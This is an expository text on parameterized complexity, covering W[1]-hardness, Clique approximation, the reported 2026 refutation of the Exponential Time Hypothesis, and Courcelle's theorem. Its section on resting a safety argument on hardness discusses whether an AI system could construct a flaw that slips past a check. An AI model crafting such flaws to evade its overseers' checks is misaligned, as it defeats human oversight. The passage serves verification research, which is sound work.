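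This problem is also W[1]-complete. Clique reduces to it through a machine that writes the names of any k sources on its tape and then compares every pair. The machine's table of moves includes the list of corroborations, so if it has u in memory and reads v, it can continue only if u and v corroborate each other. It accepts within a few times k² steps exactly when there is a clique of size k. The reduction in the other direction follows from work by Liming Cai, Jianer Chen, Downey and Fellows.

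Proof search has the same form. Suppose each step of a proof applies one lemma from a library of 100,000. There are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten steps, but checking a given sequence takes only ten look-ups. For any fixed number of steps k, finding and checking a proof both take polynomial time. However, checking needs only about k look-ups, whereas finding is W[1]-hard if the rules can be arbitrary. This hardness result describes the worst case, and a good prover can exploit the structure of real libraries.

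There are similar results for particular proof systems. Resolution is a simple system for showing that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, and many automatic solvers rely on it. Downey cites a theorem by Michael Alekhnovich and Alexander Razborov: unless randomized FPT algorithms can solve everything in W[P], no algorithm finds resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. (Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed in 2019 that assuming P ≠ NP is enough.)

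So a problem can be W[1]-hard and still easy for a verifier who receives the solution. If an AI system names ten sources that it says all agree with each other, a person can confirm this with 45 judgements about whether two sources agree. For Vertex Cover, which is FPT, confirming a list of ten deletions means judging all 12.4 million or so pairs among the remaining 4,990 statements. If human judgements are the scarce resource, Clique is therefore far easier to check than Vertex Cover, even though it is harder for a computer to solve.

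This holds only when the answer is yes. If the system reports that no ten sources corroborate one another, it might support the report by dividing the sources into nine groups with no corroboration inside any group, as in the earlier example. A computer with the full list of corroborations can check such a division quickly, but one may not exist even when the report is correct. Some graphs with no three vertices all joined to one another need a hundred groups, and others need more, without limit. Because Clique is NP-complete, NP would equal coNP if every "no" answer had a short certificate of any kind.

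### The evidence that FPT ≠ W[1]

A problem is W[1]-hard if an FPT algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1]. W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm only if FPT ≠ W[1], which is a conjecture. A proof is a long way off, because it would also prove P ≠ NP. Marx (2021) notes in *Complexity of parameterized problems* that if P = NP, then Clique has a polynomial-time algorithm and is therefore FPT.

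The main argument for the conjecture is intuitive. A Turing machine's table of moves can be completely arbitrary, so it need not indicate which moves lead to acceptance, and there seems to be no way to find out except by trying them. Downey says he would find it hard to believe that P ≠ NP but that, say, |M|³ steps always suffice to tell whether a machine M accepts within k steps, whatever k is. Another argument is that researchers have long failed to find an FPT algorithm for any of the many W[1]-hard problems, even though an algorithm for any one of them would give one for Clique.

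Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave another reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT (deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be true) in less than exponential time, and Downey and Fellows had shown that FPT = W[1] would give such an algorithm. Algorithms like the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) have removed that reason. FPT ≠ W[1] can still be true, and the W[1]-hardness proofs are unaffected because they never used the hypothesis.

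But the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does weaken the case for FPT ≠ W[1]. Bottesch (2017), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, mentions a class called M[1], which lies inside W[1] and equals FPT exactly when the hypothesis is false. He took the similarities between M[1] and W[1] as a sign that FPT ≠ W[1] might be nearly as strong an assumption as the hypothesis. We now know that M[1] equals FPT. The case for the hypothesis had also rested largely on people's failure to find a better algorithm, so W[1]-hardness now looks like a good reason not to expect an FPT algorithm soon, but a weaker reason to think that none exists.

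Bottesch had already given reasons for caution, one of which concerns how much guessing a computer cannot replace if the conjecture is true. Naming ten of 5,000 sources takes about 123 bits, and naming k of n takes about k · log n. If k is a constant, a computer can try all the possibilities in polynomial time. Now let k be some function h(n) that grows without limit, however slowly. Cai, Chen, Downey and Fellows proved that FPT ≠ W[P] holds exactly when, for *every* such h that is easy to compute, some problem solvable with about h(n) · log n guessed bits is not in P. Since W[1] lies inside W[P], anyone who believes FPT ≠ W[1] must also accept this for every such h. One possible h is the iterated logarithm, the number of times one must take logarithms to get from n down to 1, which is at most 5 for any input that could physically exist. Bottesch doubts that intuition is much of a guide to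 such tiny amounts of guessing.

Another reason comes from Yijia Chen, Jörg Flum and Martin Grohe's description of the classes in terms of machines, which *Relativization and Interactive Proof Systems in Parameterized Complexity Theory* (Bottesch, 2017) sets out. A machine for a W[1] problem can do an ordinary FPT computation first, but it must make all its guesses in the last h(k) steps, so it has little time to check them. A machine for W[P] also makes at most h(k) guesses, but it can follow them with a long computation. An NP machine gains nothing from an instant subroutine for problems in P, because it has time to solve them itself. Bottesch proved that a W[1] machine with a suitably restricted subroutine for FPT problems can solve everything in W[P]. So either W[1] = W[P], which few expect, or FPT takes up more of W[1] than P does of NP. This makes the analogy with P and NP less reliable,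 and much of the conjecture's appeal comes from that analogy.

### Settling for a smaller group

Suppose ten corroborating sources exist and we would settle for finding five. Checking all 2.6 × 10¹⁶ groups of five would take about ten months at a billion groups a second. In general, exhaustive search for a clique smaller by a factor of ρ takes about n^(k/ρ) steps, so k is still in the exponent.

Bingkai Lin proved that FPT algorithms can't do this for any constant factor, unless Clique itself is FPT. Many researchers had expected such a proof to need a parameterized version of the PCP theorem, a result about proofs that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits of them. *Constant Approximating k-Clique is W[1]-hard* (2021) proves the result without one.

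A graph with no clique of ten vertices may still have one of nine, and an algorithm that may return a clique half the largest size cannot tell the two cases apart. A reduction therefore has to widen the gap. *Simple Combinatorial Construction of the k^o(1)-Lower Bound* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2023) turns a gap between k and k − 1 into one between q^k and q^(k−1). With k = 10 and q = 2, the new graph has a clique of 1,024 vertices if the original had a clique of ten, and otherwise has none larger than 512. An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than two would therefore solve the original problem exactly. Since q can be any function of k, the factor can grow, but the new parameter q^k grows much faster. The result rules out factors of k^o(1), which grow more slowly than any fixed power of the parameter. *Almost Polynomial Factor Inapproximability for Parameterized k-Clique*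 (2021) had already ruled out factors of this kind using randomized reductions. All these results assume only FPT ≠ W[1] or a randomized version of it.

Stronger hardness results required stronger assumptions than FPT ≠ W[1]. Parinya Chalermsook and colleagues ruled out FPT approximation at every ratio, so no FPT algorithm could guarantee a clique whose size grew with k. They assumed Gap-ETH, a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) that is false if ETH is. The survey also lists a lower bound of n^Ω(log k) on the time for any constant factor, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to log k. That bound assumes ETH. *Improved Hardness of Approximating k-Clique under ETH* (2023) assumes it for its bounds too. Without these results, those based on FPT ≠ W[1] leave open whether an FPT algorithm could always find √k of the k vertices, for example a hundred of ten thousand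 sources that all corroborate one another.

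## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: the lower bounds built on it and its refutation

If FPT ≠ W[1], then Clique has no FPT algorithm, but this doesn't settle whether Clique's running time could fall from n^k to something like n^√k, or how far the base in 1.25284^k for Vertex Cover could drop. For about 25 years researchers answered such questions by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, we are given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three parts, and must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments takes about 2^n steps, and by 2019 better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.307^n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

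The strong version, SETH, concerns r-SAT, the same problem with up to r parts per clause (usually called k-SAT, but k is the parameter here). SETH is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is an r for which no algorithm solves r-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Exhaustive search would then become almost unbeatable as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH and also gives lower bounds for problems in P. One example in Computational Complexity is searching n lists of zeros and ones for two that never have a 1 in the same position. Under SETH, this takes nearly n² steps once the lists' length grows faster than log n.

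### From clauses to graphs

A textbook reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a Vertex Cover instance. Each variable x becomes two joined vertices, one for the literal "x" and one for the literal "not x". Each clause becomes a triangle with one corner for each of its literals, and each corner is joined to the variable vertex for the same literal. Any cover needs at least one vertex from each pair and two from each triangle, so it needs at least n + 2m vertices in total. A cover of exactly this size exists if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Given such an assignment, the cover consists of the true literal from each pair and two corners from each triangle, leaving out one corner whose literal is true.

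So k = n + 2m. Suppose an algorithm solved Vertex Cover in 2^o(k) steps times a polynomial, where o(k) is any function that grows more slowly than k, such as k/log k. It could then be used to solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n+m) steps. This does not yet contradict ETH, because a formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses, and an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n³ can still be much larger than n.

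Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane closed the gap with the sparsification lemma. For every ε > 0, a computer can replace an r-SAT formula with at most 2^(εn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most C·n clauses, where C depends only on ε and r. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new ones is. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as branching on a piece that many clauses share. If x occurs in a thousand clauses of the form "x or y or z", then either x is true and all thousand disappear, or x is false and all thousand become shorter. If ε is smaller than the constant c in ETH and every sparse formula could be solved in 2^o(n) steps, solving all of them would take fewer than 2^(cn) steps, which would contradict ETH. So under ETH, the base for Vertex Cover could keep falling but had to stay above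 some number greater than 1.

For Clique, the reduction splits the m clauses of a sparse formula into k groups of m/k clauses. Each vertex of the graph represents one way of setting a group's variables that satisfies all the clauses in the group. A clause with three variables has seven satisfying settings, so a group has at most 7^(m/k) vertices. The reduction joins two vertices if they come from different groups and agree on every variable they share. A clique of size k contains one setting from each group, and because these settings agree, they combine into an assignment that satisfies the formula. For example, 30 clauses in ten groups of three give at most 343 vertices per group and 3,430 in all.

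Suppose an algorithm found cliques of size k among N vertices in f(k)·N^o(k) steps. Since N is at most k·7^(m/k), N^o(k) is 2^o(m). If k grows slowly enough with m to keep f(k) small, the algorithm solves the formula in 2^o(m) steps, which contradicts ETH. This is how Jianer Chen and three co-authors concluded that the exponent for Clique must grow in proportion to k.

### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false. For every fixed r, its algorithm solves r-SAT in

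2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, times a polynomial in the number of variables and clauses. This exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, so SETH is false too. Anthropic followed with its own algorithm. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both companies formalized their results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, although OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained, as John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

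Both companies' algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which also settles whether there are any. Each clause can be written as a small table, with a 1 for each setting of its variables that satisfies it and a 0 for the others. For a given assignment, multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. Adding these products over all 2^n assignments gives the count. A computer can avoid listing every assignment by doing the additions in a different order. If x occurs in only two clauses, for example, it can sum over x first, which merges the two tables into one that no longer involves x. Mathematicians call such a collection of linked tables a tensor network. For some formulas, every order of merging eventually produces a table with a constant fraction of all the variables. A table with w variables has 2^w entries, so reordering alone still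 takes exponential time on these formulas.

Molter (2026) calls the approach the tensor-network method in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. According to *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), OpenAI's proof relies on a new decomposition of the identity matrix. In a tensor network, an identity matrix can link two copies of a variable, because its entries are 1 where the copies agree and 0 where they differ. Replacing it with a sum of other matrices splits the calculation into a sum of calculations, which may require less computation in total if the matrices are well chosen.

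The saving is very small. For a million variables, n log log n/√log n is about 967,000 with logarithms to base 2, before multiplying by the hidden constant, while the older 1.307^n algorithm has a base-2 exponent of about 386,000. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version achieving the stated bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2 to the power of ten billion. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) puts the point where Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force at 10^10000 variables, and no computer could store an input as large as any of these thresholds.

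### What is false and what is only unsupported

The lower bound for Vertex Cover is false, though other bounds derived from the refuted hypothesis may still be true. A faster algorithm starts with the linear-programming kernel, which has at most 2k vertices, and gives each vertex a variable that is true if the vertex is in the cover. Each edge becomes a two-variable clause. A circuit of about 2k small adders can count the true variables, and with one extra variable per gate, short clauses can describe the circuit and require the total to be at most k. The formula then has O(k) variables. It may have nearly 2k² clauses for the edges, but the number of clauses affects the running time only polynomially. OpenAI's algorithm therefore solves Vertex Cover in 2^O(k log log k/√log k) steps times a polynomial, which for large enough k is faster than c^k for every fixed c > 1. For any k that could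 occur in practice, the 1.25284^k algorithm is still much faster.

A similar encoding, with a clause for each pair of non-adjacent vertices, finds the largest clique in an n-vertex graph in 2^o(n) steps, which ETH had also ruled out.

A 2^o(n) algorithm does not help with Clique when k is the parameter, since n^k is already far smaller if k is small. A more compact encoding identifies each chosen source by its number in binary. Choosing ten of 5,000 sources then takes 13 bits each, or 130 variables. But excluding a pair of sources that do not corroborate each other takes a clause with 26 parts. This length grows with log n, whereas the new algorithms need a fixed limit on clause length. The bound f(k)·n^o(k) for Clique therefore no longer has a proof, but nobody has found an algorithm that beats it. Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman are also unaffected, because translating them into 3-SAT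 adds too many variables. Computational Complexity notes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, which is far faster than the OpenAI result.

Clique has become somewhat easier in another way. Nešetřil and Poljak's method depends on the speed of matrix multiplication, and in October OpenAI lowered the matrix multiplication exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25, which reduces the running time for Clique from roughly n^(0.79k) to n^(0.75k). The following month OpenAI proved 2.25 optimal for arithmetic circuits, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts. But also in November, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted the k-Clique hypothesis, that nothing beats the matrix method for fixed k, in *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. Their algorithm does not approach n^o(k), let alone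 FPT. When Brunner and colleagues apply it to graphs with k² vertices, it improves only the constant in an exponent that is still proportional to k log k.

The proof that k-Path has no polynomial kernel unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly does not use ETH, so it still holds, as do the W[1]-hardness results. The refutation does not settle P versus NP, and in December 2026 Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon.

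### Why ETH could fail without FPT = W[1]

The class M[1] shows why FPT = W[1] would make ETH false, and why the converse does not follow. Its typical problem is 3-SAT with padding: the input has length N, but the formula in it has only k · log N variables. Exhaustive search takes 2^(k log N) = N^k steps, which is the XP form. A subexponential algorithm does better. Once N is large enough compared with k, its exponent is at most log N, so it takes at most N steps times a polynomial, and for smaller N the cost has a bound that depends only on k. The padded problem is then FPT. A similar argument works in reverse, so M[1] = FPT exactly when ETH is false. (Strictly, this concerns a version of ETH in which one can compute how large n must be for a given saving. The new algorithms refute that version too.)

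The reduction from 3-SAT to Clique places M[1] inside W[1]. After sparsification, a formula with k · log N variables can be split into k groups of O(log N) clauses, and each group produces polynomially many vertices in N. An FPT algorithm for Clique would therefore solve the padded problem and refute ETH.

An argument in the other direction would require a reduction from Clique to padded formulas. A formula with k · log N variables and short clauses has at most a fixed power of k · log N different clauses, while a list of corroborations among N sources has about N²/2 independent entries. This difference does not rule out a reduction, because a reduction only has to preserve the answer. But since M[1] now equals FPT, finding one would prove FPT = W[1].

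### Replacement hypotheses

Molter recovers many of the old bounds by assuming only FPT ≠ W[1]. The method resembles the padding argument. Suppose a reduction turns a Clique instance with n vertices and parameter k into an instance of another problem whose parameter p is at most g(k) · log n. If an algorithm solved that problem in 2^o(p) times a polynomial number of steps, then for large enough p the exponent would be at most p/g(k) ≤ log n. The exponential factor would then be at most n, so Clique would be FPT.

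The binary encoding of the 5,000 sources is such a reduction, with p = 130. So no algorithm of this kind can solve satisfiability in 2^o(n) steps when clauses may have any length, unless FPT = W[1]. The new algorithms therefore probably need their limit on clause length. Molter collects other bounds that earlier reductions already support and proves seven new ones, six of which match the growth rates of the old ETH bounds. The exception is graph colouring parameterized by the size of the smallest vertex cover, where the new bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor in the exponent. As in the argument about M[1], all of this requires a computable point at which each saving begins.

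Brunner and colleagues instead return to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which states that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. OpenAI's exponent is consistent with SH, because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds even n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables in place of L. Most of the old reductions then work with a slight loss in the exponent, so SH rules out algorithms for Vertex Cover that take 2^(k^0.99) steps. But the resulting lower bounds are too coarse to separate an exponent of k from one of k log k.

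To keep such distinctions, Szeider proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis. The vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the question is whether there is a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice takes k^k = 2^(k log k) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm runs in 2^o(k log k) time. The table compares some of the old bounds with their replacements, omitting polynomial factors.

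| Problem and parameter | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under a surviving hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, size k | 2^o(k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)), under SH |
| Vertex Cover on planar graphs, size k | 2^o(√k) | 2^(k^(1/2−ε)), under SH |
| Independent Set, treewidth t | 2^o(t) | 2^o(t), under FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Fewest colours for a graph, treewidth t | 2^o(t log t) | 2^o(t log t), under FPT ≠ W[1] |
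| Clique, size k | f(k)·n^o(k) | f(k)·n^o(k), under the k × k Clique Hypothesis |

These replacements are not equally well supported. The bound for k × k Clique used to be a consequence of ETH, and Szeider's proposal makes it an assumption. This helps track which results depend on the bound but adds no evidence that it is true. FPT ≠ W[1] seems the safest of the three, since the k × k Clique Hypothesis implies it and people have tried for decades to find FPT algorithms for W[1]-hard problems. Brunner and colleagues end with a "line of succession" of weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails as well.

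### Resting a safety argument on hardness

Fortnow defended the use of unproved assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He granted that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future. His prediction held for ten years, and then researchers refuted several assumptions within weeks of one another. On 5 October 2026, Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted the conjectures that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps and that finding all shortest paths in a network takes essentially n³. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. In November, Fischer's *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* refuted a conjecture about cliques in structures that relate three or more items at a time. Fischer credits the proof almost entirely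 to AI.

The case for these conjectures had been thin. William Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had written down his reasons two years earlier and published them unchanged in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons for the three-number problem were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and that he thought none existed. He had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, which is that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would put every problem in NP into P. That reason gives ETH little support, because a slightly subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not carry over to most of NP. The existence of such an algorithm therefore contradicted little else that people believed.

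Even before it was refuted, ETH was a weak basis for a developer to argue that an AI system cannot construct a flaw that gets past a certain check. The argument is that constructing the flaw would mean solving a problem that takes exponential time under ETH, and the refutation removes that premise. ETH was about the worst case as n grows, so it never implied that a particular flaw in a particular program was hard to construct. People's failure to find a better algorithm is also poor evidence about what a more capable searcher can find, and a Claude model found one without human input. Listing several hardness assumptions as separate safeguards would not have helped much, since similar AI systems broke several of them in the same autumn.

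Relying on hardness results about the checker's own task is less risky than relying on the prover's inability to do something, because a faster algorithm for a check believed infeasible would help the checker. Where possible, it is better to use a check that works however powerful the prover is. When a prover supplies ten deletions that supposedly remove every contradiction from a report, a computer with the full list of contradictions can test whether the deletions remove each one, and no discovery about 3-SAT will make a wrong set of deletions pass.

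## Courcelle's theorem: checking logical properties of tree-like structures

Deciding whether three colours suffice for a graph is NP-complete, so taking the number of colours as the parameter does not help, but using the graph's shape may. Trees are easiest, since alternating two colours from the root outwards always works. Many other graphs are close enough to trees for a related method to be fast, and treewidth measures how close they are. In 1990 Bruno Courcelle proved that if a graph has small treewidth and a property can be expressed in monadic second-order logic (MSO), a computer can decide in linear time, without being given a certificate, whether the graph has that property. This covers a wide range of properties besides colouring.

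### Three-colouring a wheel

Take a wheel with a hub, h, and five rim vertices numbered 1 to 5. Each rim vertex has an edge to the hub and to its two neighbours on the rim. There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to colour the six vertices red, green and blue, and we want to know whether any of them gives the two ends of every edge different colours.

A tree decomposition of a graph is a tree whose nodes are sets of vertices, called bags, with three properties:

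- Every vertex is in at least one bag.
- For every edge, some bag contains both ends.
- The bags that contain any given vertex form a connected part of the tree.

For the wheel, three bags in a row are enough: {h, 1, 2, 3}, {h, 1, 3, 4} and {h, 1, 4, 5}. A decomposition's width is one less than the number of vertices in its largest bag, and a graph's treewidth is the smallest width among its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1. A cycle has treewidth 2, the wheel has treewidth 3, and a clique of k + 1 vertices has treewidth k.

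To check whether the wheel can be coloured with three colours, a computer goes through the bags in order and makes a table of colourings for each. The first bag has 3⁴ = 81 colourings, but only six give different colours to the two ends of every edge inside the bag. The hub takes one of three colours, and vertices 1, 2 and 3 alternate between the other two, so 1 and 3 always match. Vertex 2 appears in no later bag, so the computer can drop its colour and pass on only the colours of h, 1 and 3. In the second bag, vertex 4 must differ from h and 3, and therefore also from 1. In the third, vertex 5 has edges to h, 1 and 4, which have three different colours. This leaves no colour for vertex 5, so the table is empty and the wheel can't be coloured with three colours.

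The computer can safely forget vertex 2 because a vertex that has dropped out of the bags never returns, and by then the computer has tested each of its edges in some bag. If the tree has branches, the computer works from the leaves towards the root. Where two branches meet, it keeps a colouring of the bag only if both branches allow it.

At width w each table has at most 3^(w+1) rows, so the running time is about 3^(w+1) · n. A wheel with 5,000 vertices needs about 400,000 rows in total, whereas the number of ways to assign three colours to its vertices has 2,386 digits. But at width 20 a single table can have about ten billion rows.

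### From a formula to an automaton

Different properties need different tables. The proof of Courcelle's theorem gives a mechanical way to work out what goes in each table from an MSO formula for the property. MSO formulas can refer to single vertices, sets of vertices and the edges between vertices, using "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". For example, Bannach and Berndt (2018), in *Practical Access to Dynamic Programming on Tree Decompositions*, express three-colourability by saying that there are sets R, G and B such that every vertex is in one of them and no edge has both ends in the same set.

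The theorem states that an algorithm can decide whether an MSO sentence φ is true of a graph with n vertices and treewidth w in at most

f(φ, w) · n

steps, for some computable function f. The graph may be long, and the sentence and the treewidth together are the parameter. The theorem also holds if formulas can speak of sets of edges, which one needs in order to say that some round trip visits every vertex exactly once.

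The usual proof translates φ into a tree automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a labelled tree from the leaves to the root. Its state at each node depends only on the node's label and its states at the children, and it accepts or rejects according to its state at the root. *Courcelle's Theorem Made Dynamic* (2017) states the result in terms of automata. For each sentence and width, one automaton accepts a suitably labelled decomposition exactly when the sentence is true of the graph.

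An automaton can recognise only finitely many labels, so the 5,000 vertices can't all have their own names. If vertices in the same bag have different numbers, w + 1 numbers are enough, because a number can be reused once its vertex leaves the bags. Each node's label records which numbers are in use and which pairs of numbered vertices have an edge between them.

The construction then follows the structure of the formula. The smallest parts, such as "x and y are adjacent", have simple automata. For "and", two automata run side by side. For "not", the accepting and rejecting states swap. For "there is a set X", the new automaton guesses whether each vertex is in X and accepts if some series of guesses leads to acceptance.

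When the next step is a "not", swapping the accepting and rejecting states of a guessing automaton doesn't work. The new automaton would accept if some series of guesses fails, but it should accept only if all of them fail. The construction therefore replaces the guessing automaton with one that keeps track of every state the guesses could have led to. If the guessing automaton has q states, its replacement may have 2^q. "For every set" also needs this step, because it means "there is no set for which not".

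In the wheel example, an automaton that guesses the colours needs about 81 states for a full bag at width 3, one for each colouring. An automaton that doesn't guess needs a state for every possible *set* of surviving colourings, which makes 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, states. The tables in the example were states of this larger automaton, but the computer only had to write down the three it reached.

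### The cost of the formula

Once the automaton exists, running it takes a fixed amount of work per node. Building it can take far more work, because each time a formula switches between "some" and "every", the number of states may go from q to 2^q. Ten states can become 1,024, then about 10³⁰⁸, then 2 to the power of 10³⁰⁸. So the function f is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of switches.

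If P ≠ NP, no better construction can reduce the height of the tower of exponentials to a fixed number. A function is elementary if it grows no faster than some tower of exponentials of fixed height. Frick and Grohe (2002), in *The complexity of first-order and monadic second-order logic revisited*, proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm checks MSO sentences of length k in f(k) · p(n) steps with f elementary and p a polynomial, even on strings of length n, which are simpler than trees. The proof encodes a satisfiability problem as a string and constructs a sentence that is true of the string exactly when the problem has a solution. Because short MSO sentences can compare enormous numbers, the length k of this sentence only has to grow about as fast as the iterated logarithm of n. If f were elementary, f(k) would then stay below n for large n, and the algorithm would solve satisfiability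 in polynomial time.

This result never depended on ETH, but more precise bounds did. Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Bounds for Courcelle's Theorem*, group the quantifiers ("some" and "every") at the front of a formula into d blocks, each of a single kind. For a fixed formula, their algorithm's running time depends on the treewidth through a tower of height d − 1. Three-colourability has two blocks, one saying that some sets exist and one about every vertex, which gives a single exponential, like the 3^(w+1) above. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds under ETH in July 2026. Those bounds lost their basis three months later, but the algorithm is unaffected.

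The running time can also be a sum of one term that depends on the graph's size and another that depends on the formula and treewidth. The simple way to convert f(k) · n into a sum raises n to n², but the algorithm in *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, 2026) needs only on the order of n + m steps plus f(φ, w), where m is the number of edges, φ is the formula and w is the treewidth. The algorithm cuts most of the decomposition into fairly large pieces, each of which touches the rest of the graph at only a few vertices. It computes in advance a table of how every possible piece of that size would behave, then looks up the pieces that occur. The table depends on the formula and the treewidth but not on the graph, so in principle someone who wants to check many long objects against one specification could compute it just once.

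### What implementations manage

The best-known program for building such automata is MONA. According to Kneis, Langer and Rossmanith (2011), in *Courcelle's Theorem*, it often produces surprisingly small automata, but it failed on graph connectivity and, even for grids two vertices wide, on three-colourability. The intermediate automata may be too large to store even when the final one is small, and this construction takes place before the program reads a graph.

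Kneis and colleagues' program evaluates the formula directly instead of building the automaton. It works up the decomposition and stores only the situations that can arise in the given graph. For example, if the graph contains no triangle, the program skips the cases that involve choosing one, whereas an automaton must cover them because it has to work for every graph. The program decided three-colourability for a 6 × 33 grid, which has treewidth 6, in about 21 seconds with 8 MB of memory. Its worst-case running time is still a tower of exponentials.

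Bannach and Berndt compared four programs on three-colouring, using graphs with 18 to 956 vertices and treewidth 3 to 13. D-Flat and Sequoia accept very general problems. Jatatosk accepts only a fragment of MSO with little alternation between "some" and "every", and the Jdrasil program is a colouring algorithm of about 120 lines.

| Program | Mean time (seconds) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
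| Jdrasil colouring program | 36.5 | 21 |
| Jatatosk | 42.6 | 24.5 |
| D-Flat | 478 | 3.5 |
| Sequoia | 715 | 20.5 |

The general programs had lower median running times than Jatatosk but were extremely slow on some graphs. With little loss of speed, restricting the logic made running times far more predictable, which matters if a check has to finish every time. The syntax of a Jatatosk formula also gives a bound on its running time.

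### First-order logic on other graphs

*Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems* (2024) describes how Courcelle's theorem extends to graphs of small clique-width, a measure that can be small even for dense graphs such as cliques. But MSO is too expressive for many other natural classes. For example, three-colouring is NP-complete even for planar graphs, which can be drawn without edges crossing. An FPT algorithm for MSO on planar graphs, with the formula as the parameter, would solve this problem in polynomial time.

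First-order logic can quantify over vertices but not over sets of vertices. It cannot express three-colourability, but it can express that ten sources all corroborate one another, or that ten sources together corroborate all the others. Checking a fixed sentence by trying all choices of vertices takes polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with the number of quantifiers. On arbitrary graphs there is probably no FPT algorithm for this problem, since one would also solve Clique in FPT time.

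Researchers spent decades finding classes of graphs for which first-order checking is FPT. In 1996, Detlef Seese showed this for graphs in which no vertex has many edges. Later work extended the result to planar graphs and to the much larger family of "nowhere dense" classes, which covers most kinds of sparse graph. *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes* (Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk, November 2026) settled the question for every class closed under deleting vertices. If such a class is monadically dependent, their algorithm checks any fixed first-order sentence in about n^(3+ε) steps, for any ε > 0. Otherwise, checking is as hard as on arbitrary graphs. All their results have machine-checked proofs in Lean.

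A class of graphs is monadically dependent if no fixed first-order formula can recover every possible graph from coloured graphs in the class. One class that fails this test consists of all graphs made by taking a graph and putting a new vertex in the middle of each edge. These graphs look sparse, since each new vertex has only two edges, but the formula "x and y have a common neighbour", applied to the old vertices, recovers the original graph. An FPT algorithm for this class would therefore give one for all graphs.

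The algorithm uses a new kind of decomposition, which Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues (2026), in *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width*, showed how to compute in nearly cubic time. Its width may grow with n, though more slowly than any fixed power of n. Earlier algorithms took time that was a tower of exponentials in the width, so even slow growth in the width would have made them too slow. The tower comes from counting all the ways in which vertices could behave with respect to short formulas. In a monadically dependent class, only polynomially many of these occur relative to a given set of vertices, and the new algorithm's running time depends on the ones that occur. Kneis and colleagues gained speed in a similar way, by ignoring situations that could not arise in their input.

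The result is far from practical use. Frick and Grohe proved that f cannot be elementary for first-order logic, even on trees, unless FPT equals AW[*], a class that contains W[1], W[2] and so on. Dreier and colleagues don't even require f to be computable.

### Programs and networks

Programs are one kind of object that people want to check, and their control-flow graphs usually have small treewidth. A control-flow graph has a vertex for each instruction or test and an edge wherever one can follow another. Mikkel Thorup showed in 1998 that programs without "goto" have control-flow graphs of small treewidth, with bounds of 3 for Algol and Pascal and 6 for C. Constructs such as loops with early exits each add at most one to the treewidth. A later counterexample raised the figure for C to 7.

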